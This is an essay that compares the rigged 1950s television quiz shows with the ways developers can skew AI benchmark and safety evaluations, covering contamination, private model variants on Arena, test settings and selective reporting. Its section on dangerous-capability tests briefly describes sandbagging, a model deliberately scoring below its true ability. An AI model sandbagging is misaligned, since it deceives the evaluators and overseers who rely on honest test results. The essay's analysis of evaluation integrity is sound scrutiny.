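# The 1950s quiz show scandals as a precedent for rules against rigged AI evaluations

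## How the quiz shows were rigged and how they were found out

In the quiz show scandals of 1958 and 1959, the public learned that producers of popular American television quizzes had secretly arranged who would win. They had offered large cash prizes and presented the shows as honest tests of knowledge. A New York grand jury and then a House subcommittee took evidence from the people involved. The networks dropped the shows, and in September 1960 a new law made it a federal crime to rig a broadcast contest.

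Buyers, journalists and governments now compare artificial intelligence (AI) models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, the companies and groups that train the models, also run safety tests before they release one. All such tests are called evaluations, and the developer often writes the test, pays for it, sees the questions beforehand or runs it. Rigging means deliberately and secretly arranging the result of a test or contest while presenting it as honest, so none of these practices is rigging in itself. The quiz shows are relevant because people who had a large stake in the result of a public test also had control over it. How well the rules of 1960 suit AI depends a good deal on how the rigging worked, which is unusually well documented because many of the people who did it eventually described it under oath.

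### Who made the shows

Big-money television quizzes began on June 7, 1955, when CBS first broadcast *The $64,000 Question*. Its creator, Lou Cowan, had adapted a radio quiz and raised the top prize from $64 to $64,000. Within ten weeks 47 million people were watching, according to PBS's *The Quiz Show Scandal* (1992), a documentary that drew on interviews with several of the quiz producers. Imitators followed, and by 1958 there were 24 prime-time network quizzes, according to History Matters' *A Sop to the Public at Large*, an archive page that reproduces one contestant's testimony to Congress.

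Several companies shared responsibility for each show. The clearest account of this is the Department of Justice's *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959), which Attorney General William Rogers sent to President Eisenhower at the end of that year. A sponsor, such as the cosmetics company Revlon, paid for the program and the air time to reach the audience with its commercials. An advertising agency dealt with the network on the sponsor's behalf. The network, usually CBS or NBC, sold the time and relayed the program to local stations. In many cases an independent production company (a "packager") had devised the show, and its staff chose the contestants and the questions. The contestants were members of the public who had applied and passed a screening.

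Of these parties, only the local stations held federal licenses. The law made the station owner answerable for the honesty of a program that the owner usually had not helped make. The packager knew how the program worked but had no license to lose. The networks were licensees only for the few stations they owned, and they did not always own the shows they broadcast. *The $64,000 Question* was broadcast from a CBS studio but belonged to Cowan's company, an arrangement that left Revlon free to exert a good deal of influence, according to Cosmetics and Skin, a website on the history of the beauty business. NBC did buy *Twenty-One*, the most notorious of the rigged shows, from its producers, Jack Barry and Dan Enright, as part of a $2.2 million deal in May 1957, according to Television Digest (1959). By then the show had been rigged for more than six months.

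### *Twenty-One* and its honest first night

*Twenty-One* was based on the card game. Two contestants stood in separate booths where neither could hear the other. The host, Barry, announced a category, and each contestant in turn chose a question worth one to eleven points, with harder questions worth more. A right answer added the points and a wrong one subtracted them, but a score could not fall below zero. The first to reach 21 won. After a certain number of questions, a contestant could also stop the game in the hope of being ahead, without knowing the opponent's score. The winner received $500 for each point of the lead. After a tie, the pair played again at $1,000 a point, and each further tie raised the rate by $500. When a champion lost, the new champion's winnings came out of the old champion's total.

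The first broadcast, on September 12, 1956, was a genuine contest, and the contestants missed question after question. Enright told PBS that the show was "just plain dull", and that the sponsor, Pharmaceuticals, Inc., maker of the tonic Geritol, telephoned the next morning to insist that nothing like it happen again. By his account, he and Barry decided to rig the show from then on. American Heritage's *The Quiz-Show Scandal* also attributes the rigging to the contestants' poor performance, but describes some weeks of floundering and scores of 0 to 0 before Enright acted in October, without Barry's knowledge.

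Another producer, Edward Jurist, gave Congress a more general explanation in testimony that History Matters' *Every Effort Was Made to Control the Shows* reproduces. Jurist had worked with quiz questions for years, and offered to bet a thousand dollars to one that he could not answer more than two of any ten questions a congressman might make up. He argued that the world holds so many facts that real people asked random questions would mostly fail. His argument was self-serving but probably true, and *Twenty-One* drew its questions from 108 categories. The producers could have made the questions easier, but they kept them hard, presumably because the audience tuned in to see someone who could answer hard questions.

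### Supplying the answers

The cruder method was to give the contestant the answers. On October 16, 1956, the evening before a broadcast, Enright visited Herbert Stempel at home. Stempel was a 29-year-old army veteran studying at New York's City College who had answered 251 of the 363 questions on the show's entrance test. In the testimony at History Matters, Stempel described how Enright took him through a stack of question cards, supplied the answers he did not know, and asked how he would like to win $25,000. Stempel was to play for nine points twice and stop at 18. He did so the next night and won 18 to 0, earning $9,000 at $500 a point.

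Enright scripted Stempel's appearance and delivery as well as his answers. Stempel was to play a penniless ex-soldier working his way through college, so Enright ordered a severe haircut and picked out an ill-fitting suit from his wardrobe that had belonged to his late father-in-law. Stempel learned when to pause, when to stutter and how to sigh into the microphone. The staff refused to turn on the air conditioning in the booth, which made him sweat, and he was told to pat his brow with the handkerchief and not smear it. He found the answers easy to remember but the stage directions hard. He received his instructions every Tuesday and rehearsed on the Wednesday before the show.

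Suspense was one reason for such close control, and money was another. Stempel testified that Enright told him the sponsor allowed about $10,000 a week for prizes, Enright had to pay anything above that himself, and anything saved was profit. Around the fifth week, Enright had Stempel sign an agreement to accept less than his announced winnings. Enright also paid him an advance of $18,500 while Stempel was still champion. Under the published rules, Stempel could have lost everything he had won, so counsel to the House subcommittee inferred that the advance was safe only if Enright already knew how the games would end.

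Stempel's wins ended on December 5, 1956. The day before, Enright had told him that his popularity had reached a plateau and that he would lose to a new challenger, Charles Van Doren, partly by failing to name the film that had won the Academy Award for 1955. The answer was *Marty*, which Stempel had seen three times. Enright reasoned that the public would enjoy knowing something that the genius did not. Stempel asked to play the match honestly and offered to give back some of the money, but Enright refused. Ties were useful because they raised the stakes. The two men had tied three games the week before and tied a fourth that night, so the fifth was worth $2,500 a point. Van Doren won it 18 to 10, which moved $20,000 from Stempel to him and reduced Stempel's winnings from $69,500 to $49,500.

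Van Doren taught English at Columbia University and came from a well-known literary family. He says in History Matters' *The Truth Is the Only Thing with Which a Man Can Live* that Albert Freedman, who produced the show under Enright, invited him to his apartment and asked him, as a favor, to agree to a tie. When Van Doren asked to go on without help, Freedman told him that Stempel knew too much to be beaten fairly, that such help was ordinary show business, and that a likable professor on television would do education a service. Freedman also guaranteed him $1,000, and later $8,000. He then went through the questions with Van Doren before each program, often from a script that Van Doren memorized and handed back.

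Van Doren could answer many of the questions unaided, but Freedman corrected his delivery to make the answers more entertaining. When Van Doren did not know an answer, he liked to look it up himself if there was time, out of what he called "a foolish sort of pride". Viewers could not tell which answers he already knew, which he had just looked up and which Freedman had given him. He won $129,000 over 14 weeks. Freedman also arranged his defeat. On March 11, 1957, after several ties, Van Doren failed to name the king of Belgium and lost to the lawyer Vivienne Nearing, as Columbia Magazine's *Truth and Consequences* recounts.

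### Fitting the questions to the contestant

On other shows, the producers preferred to rig the game without the contestant's knowledge. They found out what a contestant knew, then asked about that to keep him on the show or about something else to get him off it. Jurist called this the primary procedure. Mark Goodson, a rival producer, told PBS that the staff of *The $64,000 Question* would take an expert aside and ask him 200 questions in his field. They could then keep him or drop him by choosing among questions that all looked equally fair. Goodson thought that contestants who denied ever receiving answers were quite likely telling the truth.

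This kind of control did not always work. Jurist said he was guessing wildly when he estimated that 70 percent of his shows came out as he wished. Control failed completely with the psychologist Joyce Brothers, who had studied boxing to get on *The $64,000 Question*. The sponsor wanted her off, and at the $16,000 level the producers switched from questions about boxers to questions about referees, hoping to stump her, but she had studied the referees too.

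The two methods overlapped. Jurist ran *Dotto*, a daytime quiz (later also an evening one) in which right answers connected the dots in a portrait of a famous person. He testified that his staff would "inculcate" useful facts in contestants, ideally without their noticing. Antoinette Hillman did notice, and in History Matters' *A Make-Believe World*, which collects three contestants' testimony, she recalled a staff member chatting with her each morning about, say, how one would recognize the comedian Victor Borge. Borge's portrait then appeared on the show. When she tried to thank the man afterwards, he hushed her, and from then on both pretended that nothing was happening. On her last day he told her she would get no help, and she lost. Something similar happened to the Reverend Stoney Jackson on *The $64,000 Challenge*, a spin-off for past winners. A staff member asked him who had written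 a certain poem and, when he did not know, called the name after him as he left the room. He was then asked the same question in the booth.

The staff of *Dotto* also used the drawings to arrange ties. Jurist's artist drew each portrait so that the telling feature, rather than a strand of hair, appeared when the contestant who was behind needed it to guess the face.

Jurist defended the subtler method. He said that if you ask a man a question and he answers it, you have not given him the answer, and that a question that draws on what he knows does exhibit his knowledge. The subcommittee's chairman, Oren Harris, replied that the battle of wits had become a battle among producers. Jurist was right that each answer could be genuine, but the audience concluded from the show that one person knew more than another, or had mastered a whole subject and not just the parts that came up. The producers'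 choice of questions made those conclusions worthless even when every answer was honest.

### The vault, the guards and the booth

All this went on behind an elaborate display of security. On *The $64,000 Question*, the early questions came out of an IBM card-sorting machine that seemed to pick them at random. Joe Cates, who produced and directed the show, told PBS that the machine's buttons made no difference and the cards were all identical. For the larger prizes, a bank officer walked on with two armed guards and certified that the sealed envelopes had been kept in the vaults of the Manufacturers Trust Company and that nobody had seen the questions since the editors handed them over. The contestant then stepped into an isolation booth, which was not soundproof, so the crew piped in music to cover any voices from the audience.

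The booth protected against shouts from the audience, and the vault protected against theft of the questions between the day the editors sealed them and the night of the show. But the producers chose the questions and the contestants, and met the contestants in private beforehand. No safeguard covered any of those steps, so a better booth would not have prevented the rigging. The Department of Justice called the vault "meaningless" because someone simply took each question down to the bank after the producers had settled on it for a particular contestant. The banker's certificate may have been completely accurate even though the show was rigged.

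*Dotto* also had an outside checker. Viewers heard that the *Encyclopedia Americana* authenticated the questions, and for a while its staff went over each day's questions and answers by telephone. Jurist testified that they found few mistakes, stopped checking, and let the show keep making the claim. The staff had only ever checked whether the answers were correct, but it must have sounded to viewers as if they also made sure contestants didn't know the questions in advance.

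### What the sponsors gained

Revlon sponsored *The $64,000 Question* from its first broadcast until November 1958, and *The $64,000 Challenge* for most of that time. The sales figures below come from the Department of Justice. The market shares come from *Sales up; stock down* (1959), a report on the hearings in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*. They are measured against all cosmetics companies listed on stock exchanges. The report's sales figures differ from the government's by less than one percent.

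| Year | Revlon's net sales | Change on the year before | Share of listed companies' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $33,604,000 | | 30.6% |
| 1955 | $51,647,000 | +54% | 38.7% |
| 1956 | $85,768,000 | +66% | 48.8% |
| 1957 | $95,175,000 | +11% | 48.0% |
| 1958 | $110,363,000 | +16% | 48.6% |

Revlon's sales more than tripled in four years, and most of the rise came in the show's first year and a half. It is unclear how much of the rise the show caused. Revlon was spending about $8 million a year on television, and its former vice president Martin Revson said only that the quizzes had "helped". But the show cost Revlon roughly $80,000 a week, including some $15,000 in prize money, so it would have been a bargain even if it caused only a small part of the growth. Net sales at Pharmaceuticals, Inc., which sponsored *Twenty-One*, also rose, from about $20 million in 1956 to $30 million in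 1957. Its sales of Geritol rose 71.4 percent in the three weeks before February 25, 1957, when Van Doren was champion and had just appeared on the cover of *Time*. The incentive depended little on whether the shows caused these increases, because everyone in the business believed that a bigger audience sold more goods.

George Abrams, Revlon's former head of advertising, testified that the company bought overnight telephone surveys and charted the ratings beside the contestants' names. Each week the producers, the agency and Revlon's executives met to discuss these charts, and Revlon's side expressed what Abrams called "our desires for the ultimate disposition of many contestants". The contract gave Revlon very little say over how the show was made. Goodson remembered a meeting in the show's production office where someone left to take a call from Charles Revson, Revlon's president, and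 came back and said that Revson found an expert on Lincoln boring and wanted the show to "stiff him".

The witnesses disagreed about who had understood what. Broadcasting (1959) reported that Robert Foreman, of Revlon's agency BBDO, told the subcommittee that the wishes voiced at these meetings usually came true. He had assumed there was some sort of control, though nothing as blatant as handing out answers. James Webb, the head of another agency, attended meetings but suspected nothing. The executive producer, Steven Carlin, said Revlon wanted better ratings and made no issue of how to get them. Charles Revson always denied any part in rigging. Most of these people may have been telling the truth, since a sponsor who reads out the ratings and says which contestants ought to stay does not need to ask for rigging. Abrams himself thought that this pressure had led the producers to fix the shows.

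### The insiders

Some outsiders were suspicious. *Time* looked into the shows in April 1957 and *Look* in August, but according to American Heritage, both concluded that producers used a showmanship or control that fell short of dishonesty. Contestants, most of whom had a grievance, provided the evidence that brought the shows down.

Dale Logue was among the first contestants to complain. She missed a question in the warm-up for *The Big Surprise*, was asked the same question on the air, and sued, claiming that the producers had used it to get rid of her. Such a claim was hard to prove because a producer could always call the repetition a coincidence. In December 1956 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, also received a contestant's complaint about the show, but its staff eventually closed the file, relying on the producer's sworn denial.

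Stempel had a far bigger story but no documents. In February 1957 he told the whole story to a reporter at the *New York Post*, but the paper feared a libel suit and did not print it. Jack O'Brian of the *Journal-American* believed him, but that paper's lawyers wanted proof. Several people, including Enright's own publicity man, could have partly corroborated the story because Stempel had told them beforehand that he was going to lose, but nobody had written it down at the time. Meanwhile, Enright secretly recorded a conversation in which Stempel, who was hoping for the job Enright had promised him, appeared to admit to blackmail. Enright also got him to sign a statement that the show was honest. Jackson had no more success with his story about the poem. He wired *Time*, wrote to the *New York Times*, and then told his local paper, whose publisher advised him not to be an idiot.

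The first written evidence to reach the authorities came from *Dotto*. On May 20, 1958, a standby contestant, Edward Hilgemeier, saw the reigning champion, Marie Winn, studying a notebook backstage. After watching her win with suspicious ease, he returned to the dressing room, found the answers in the notebook and tore out the page. The opponent she had beaten settled quietly with the producers for $4,000. Hilgemeier held out, and that summer he sent an affidavit to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, and a letter to the show's sponsor, Colgate-Palmolive. CBS compared the page with a kinescope, a film of the live broadcast, and on August 16 the network and sponsor canceled the most popular show in daytime television without giving a reason. Twelve days later, two New York papers published Stempel's charges. His evidence had not improved in eighteen months, but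 by then another show had been exposed as rigged and the district attorney was investigating.

James Snodgrass, an artist who played on *Twenty-One* in the spring of 1957, had the best evidence. After his coaching sessions he went home, wrote down the questions, the answers and his instructions, and sent them to himself by registered mail. He opened one of these letters in front of the subcommittee, and the transcript is in History Matters. The letter was dated May 10 and postmarked May 11, for a program on May 13, and the New York police laboratory had confirmed that the envelope was still sealed. It gave the order in which he would name Snow White's seven dwarfs, complete with pauses, and a question about presidents that he was to get wrong by saying Ulysses S. Grant. Hilgemeier's page showed that a contestant had the answers, but people could still argue about when and how she got them,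 which the sealed and postmarked letter ruled out for Snodgrass. He volunteered that the broadcast had differed from the letter in one detail, because the staff had changed the plan in the dressing room and told him to answer a question that he had been going to miss. If anything this makes the letter more convincing, because anyone forging it afterwards would have copied what happened on the air.

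Van Doren held out longest. He had denied everything on NBC's morning program, to the district attorney and to the grand jury. When the hearings opened in October 1959, he wired the subcommittee that he was "never assisted in any form", as Time's *The Big Fix* reported that month. He then disappeared into New England for several days. By then Freedman had changed his own testimony and implicated him. Van Doren confessed in public on November 2, and Columbia accepted his resignation within hours, according to the Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson's *Van Doren Admits All Charges, Quits Teaching Post at Columbia* (1959). His statement added fairly little to the evidence Stempel, Snodgrass and Freedman had already supplied, but he was the contestant people had believed in most.

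Very few of the people producers approached seem to have objected. According to American Heritage, Freedman told Congress that he had singled out about twenty *Twenty-One* contestants and that none of the apparently respectable ones had turned him down. The shows might have gone on much longer if Enright had let Stempel down more gently, or if Winn had kept her notebook in her handbag.

### From the grand jury to the law

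- **August 25, 1958:** The office of Frank Hogan, the New York County district attorney, announces an investigation of *Dotto*, and soon extends it to *Twenty-One*.
- **September 1958:** A special grand jury convenes in New York. Over nine months it hears about 150 witnesses, roughly 100 of whom, by Hogan's later estimate, lie under oath.
- **June 10, 1959:** The grand jury hands up a long report on the rigging, and the presiding judge suppresses it.
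- **July 30, 1959:** Harris announces that the House Special Subcommittee on Legislative Oversight will hold its own inquiry.
- **October 6, 1959:** Public hearings open in Washington, with Stempel as an early witness.
- **November 2, 1959:** Van Doren confesses.
- **December 30, 1959:** Rogers sends Eisenhower the Department of Justice's report.
- **September 13, 1960:** Eisenhower signs amendments to the Communications Act, among them section 509, the ban on rigged broadcast contests.

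## Who controls and who can see the tests that rank AI models

To fix a result, the quiz producers needed only to choose the questions and have private access to the contestants. An AI test has more steps than a quiz, and in most of those steps someone makes a choice that readers of the final score never see.

### How a benchmark score comes about

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks. The evaluator, meaning whoever writes, runs or scores a test, sends the model each question with four possible answers and a short instruction, or prompt. A small program picks the chosen letter out of the reply, and the score is the share of right answers. Even for this test, practice varies. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many benchmarks itself, lists four common software packages for running it, each with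 its own wording of the prompt. The packages also differ in their default temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are.

Harder tests give the model a task, such as repairing a program. For this, the model needs a virtual computer to work on and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results.

Developers usually publish their scores when they announce a new model, and some independent groups rerun the tests and post their own figures. Public leaderboards rank models by test score or by users' votes. The best-known leaderboard based on votes began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method then estimates each model's strength from these "battles", much as chess ratings estimate players' strength from their games.

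*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls benchmarks an important lever for marketing, but it is less clear how many buyers a score wins over. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, nearly all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. This is a tiny sample of academics, and companies with large AI budgets may well behave differently. But the quiz show sponsors also chased ratings without knowing how much their shows increased sales.

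### Tests where a low score helps

Developers also test for skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A high score on these tests is bad news for the developer because it can delay a release and raise costs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company, which makes ChatGPT, from releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 because its models were reaching the top, "Critical" level for hacking, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the computing overhead during development at 20 percent and forecast longer waits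 between releases.

A developer can gain from a score that is too high on one test and too low on another. A model that deliberately scores below its true ability is sandbagging. A developer could get the same low score from a model that isn't sandbagging by testing it with too few attempts or poor tools. Enright did something similar on television when he made Stempel miss the question about *Marty*.

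Outsiders run some of these tests, but only with the developer's help, because the model is not yet on sale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of the company's models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so that testers don't mistake a refusal to answer for inability. The company let several groups read the model's written reasoning, where signs of sandbagging may appear. OpenAI offers to pay the testers whatever they find, and some decline the money. All the testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

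OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish, which it says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released go further. They require written approval before any publication and treat whatever a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Several critical assessments have been published under these terms, so the approval requirement does not block all criticism, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has refused to approve others.

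### Writing the test and paying for it

Most benchmarks come from third parties, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). However, OpenAI, a model developer, produced one of the most widely used, SWE-bench Verified. It is a subset of SWE-bench, which researchers built in 2023 from bug reports in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests taken from the original fix determine whether it passes. Many of the tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. For a year and a half, OpenAI and its competitors reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified when they announced new models.

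OpenAI did this openly, and it improved the benchmark. But anyone who writes a test knows it better than their competitors do, and decides which tasks count as fair.

A developer can fund a test even when it does not supply the questions. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but this became public only when OpenAI announced its score, as Branford and Kraft recount. Arena now gets part of its income from the companies it ranks. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and charges by the number of votes and prompts they use. This income reached $100 million a year eight months after the paid service began, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena has some protection against crude rigging because the public casts the votes and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. Its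 discretionary decisions, such as how often to show each model, are harder for outsiders to check. Revlon's weekly meetings show that a paying customer can have influence without asking for anything improper.

### Holding the questions

In a held-out test, the evaluator keeps the questions from developers so that no model can train on them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 models on 500 withheld questions about Thai law. A similar set, released for practice, shows developers what kind of question to expect.

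Keeping test questions private also prevents readers from checking them. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business software, discloses that all its authors work for a company that sells such software, and concedes that a private set of questions is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Private questions can also leak when they are used. Most leading models run only on the developer's own computers, so an evaluator must send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. OpenAI does offer outside testers an arrangement under which it retains no data. On *The $64,000 Question*, the problem arose before the questions reached the vault.

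Developers have a good reason to keep tests of dangerous skills secret, since the questions themselves may be hazardous, but they often withhold more than the questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on three leading models of spring 2025 against a published list of what a safety report should include. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were among the most detailed any developer had published by then. Yet none gave an example question, fully explained how the testers had tried to get the model to do its best, or stated concretely what result would have proved the report's conclusions wrong. Anthropic described one test, a set of 33 private questions about biological weapons, so generally that an outsider could not tell whether the questions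 called for planning or just for facts.

### Training on public questions

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, or close paraphrases of them, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers train models on huge collections of text and code from the internet, so a public benchmark is likely to end up in the training data eventually.

Flawed tasks were one of the two faults that led OpenAI to abandon its own benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail unless the model happened to pick the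 same name. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If they really were impossible, no model could honestly score much above 84 percent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the task description did not require but that later release notes for the software described. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. For at least some of the 500 tasks, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or the task's exact wording. The two faults made each other worse because a test that accepts only the original repair rewards a model for remembering it.

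None of this requires anyone to cheat, because the bug reports and repairs had been public for years and many developers train on the same software projects. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, which cast doubt on its own models' scores as well as its competitors'. But this also means that one of the companies being ranked set the standard, rejected it and recommended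 its replacement.

### Trying many versions in private

Arena lets a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, see how it does and withdraw it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this practice using about two million battles among 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 to spot unreleased entries. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before it released its Llama 4 models (43 including the separate leaderboard for images), 10 to Google and one to the startup Reka. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

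Private variants matter because every score contains some luck. Suppose a developer enters ten variants that are all equally good, and the votes measure each one with a standard error of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of the scores land within 10 points of the true level. A few will come out high by chance. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true level:

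expected best score = true level + 1.54 × 10 ≈ true level + 15

The developer publishes that score and gains 15 points without having improved anything. The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few extra variants bring most of the gain. On a chess-type rating scale like Arena's, a 15-point advantage means winning about 52 percent of battles against an equally good model instead of 50. That is a small difference, but leading models have such similar scores that it can affect their ranking.

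Singh and colleagues showed how close models' scores are by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, which runs the leaderboard. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way (a standard error of roughly 10). Four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who can pick the better of two noisy scores still gains those places by luck.

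LMArena had better objections. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that anyone could enter as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or Elon Musk's company xAI. It also objected that the paper's main figure, a gain of around 100 points from ten variants, came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper is inconsistent about this gain, since elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That fits the arithmetic above if the standard error is about 5, which roughly four times as many votes would give. The true gain from luck is probably nearer to LMArena's figure than to the paper's.

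The advantage also fades, because votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant don't have this bias and bring the score closer to its true value. If the winning score rested on 1,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones, an advantage of 15 points shrinks to 5. In September 2025 the site began to mark the scores of models that had been tested privately as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keep that label and still allow any number of private variants, whose results go only to the developer.

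Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena regards this as the system working, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the version that wins votes is also the version people get, but Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized to please voters, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Willison also objected that a developer can quietly discard dozens of entries without the public learning how they did. The public could learn a good deal from those results about how reliably a company builds good models.

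Entering more variants of a model also gives a developer more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues collected roughly three times as many of the site's prompts with three variants as with one. They found that adding Arena data to a model's training could more than double its success rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to live votes from people.

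### Choosing the settings

Two evaluators can ask the same model the same questions and get quite different scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone shifted scores by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. On another test, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface the evaluator used to reach its model. Anthropic noted that a momentary spike in memory use can exceed the test machine's limit and kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

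A standard scaffold is best for comparing models, but a custom one may better show what a model can do, and developers know how to get the most out of their own models. Readers can be misled if they compare one company's custom result with another's standard one.

The choice of test setting can also hide a model's improvement, as the o3 safety report shows. OpenAI used a test from the nonprofit SecureBio that asks models to find what went wrong in a virology experiment. It ran a version with one correct answer to pick, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. The easier version had probably hit its ceiling, which hid the improvement. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's report stated which version it had used and that SecureBio published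 its recommendation only afterward. There is therefore no sign of deceit, but a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a worrying skill. Jurist exploited the same dependence of results on how questions are set when he fitted questions to contestants.

### Choosing which scores to publish

After testing, the developer decides which results to announce. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. When a score is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

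Published scores also lack the details needed to repeat the test. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. In a separate comparison of 180 pairings reported by both the developer and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

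Selection can also happen within a single test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. The missing 23 could have changed a score by a few points at most, but rival models' scores often differ by no more than that. Developers also have some say over what others publish. Several companies' service agreements restrict customers from benchmarking their models, according to *IBIB*.

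### How honest the published numbers are

Developers have many opportunities to inflate their scores. To check for inflation, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the scores the developers had published.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
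| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Its own scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so it could have detected inflation in a single model only above about 4 to 6 points. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. In the other seven rows, the developer's score is higher than Epoch's six times, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. That average has an error of about a point, so the difference could easily be chance, and it is small even if real.

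This is good evidence that developers do not simply make up their GPQA scores, but much weaker evidence about the other points of control. If a model had trained on the questions, Epoch's score would have been just as inflated as the developer's. GPQA also has few settings to adjust, and reported scores on other tests agree less. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5 percent. They do not say that the developer's score was usually higher, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, cites research in which outside evaluators often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. Differences in settings might explain most of this without any dishonesty.

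### Who plays which part

The roles in television have fairly close counterparts in AI testing, though the boundaries fall in different places.

| Role on the quiz shows | Counterpart in AI testing | Where one company fills several roles |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who profited from the result | Developer | Developers also run most of their own tests and announce the scores |
| Packager, who chose the questions and prepared the contestants | Benchmark author or other evaluator | OpenAI selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and entered its own models |
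| Network, which put the show before the public | Leaderboard operator, or the developer's own announcement | Arena sets the rules, publishes the ranking and sells evaluations to developers |
| Contestant | Model | The developer builds the contestant and may also examine it |
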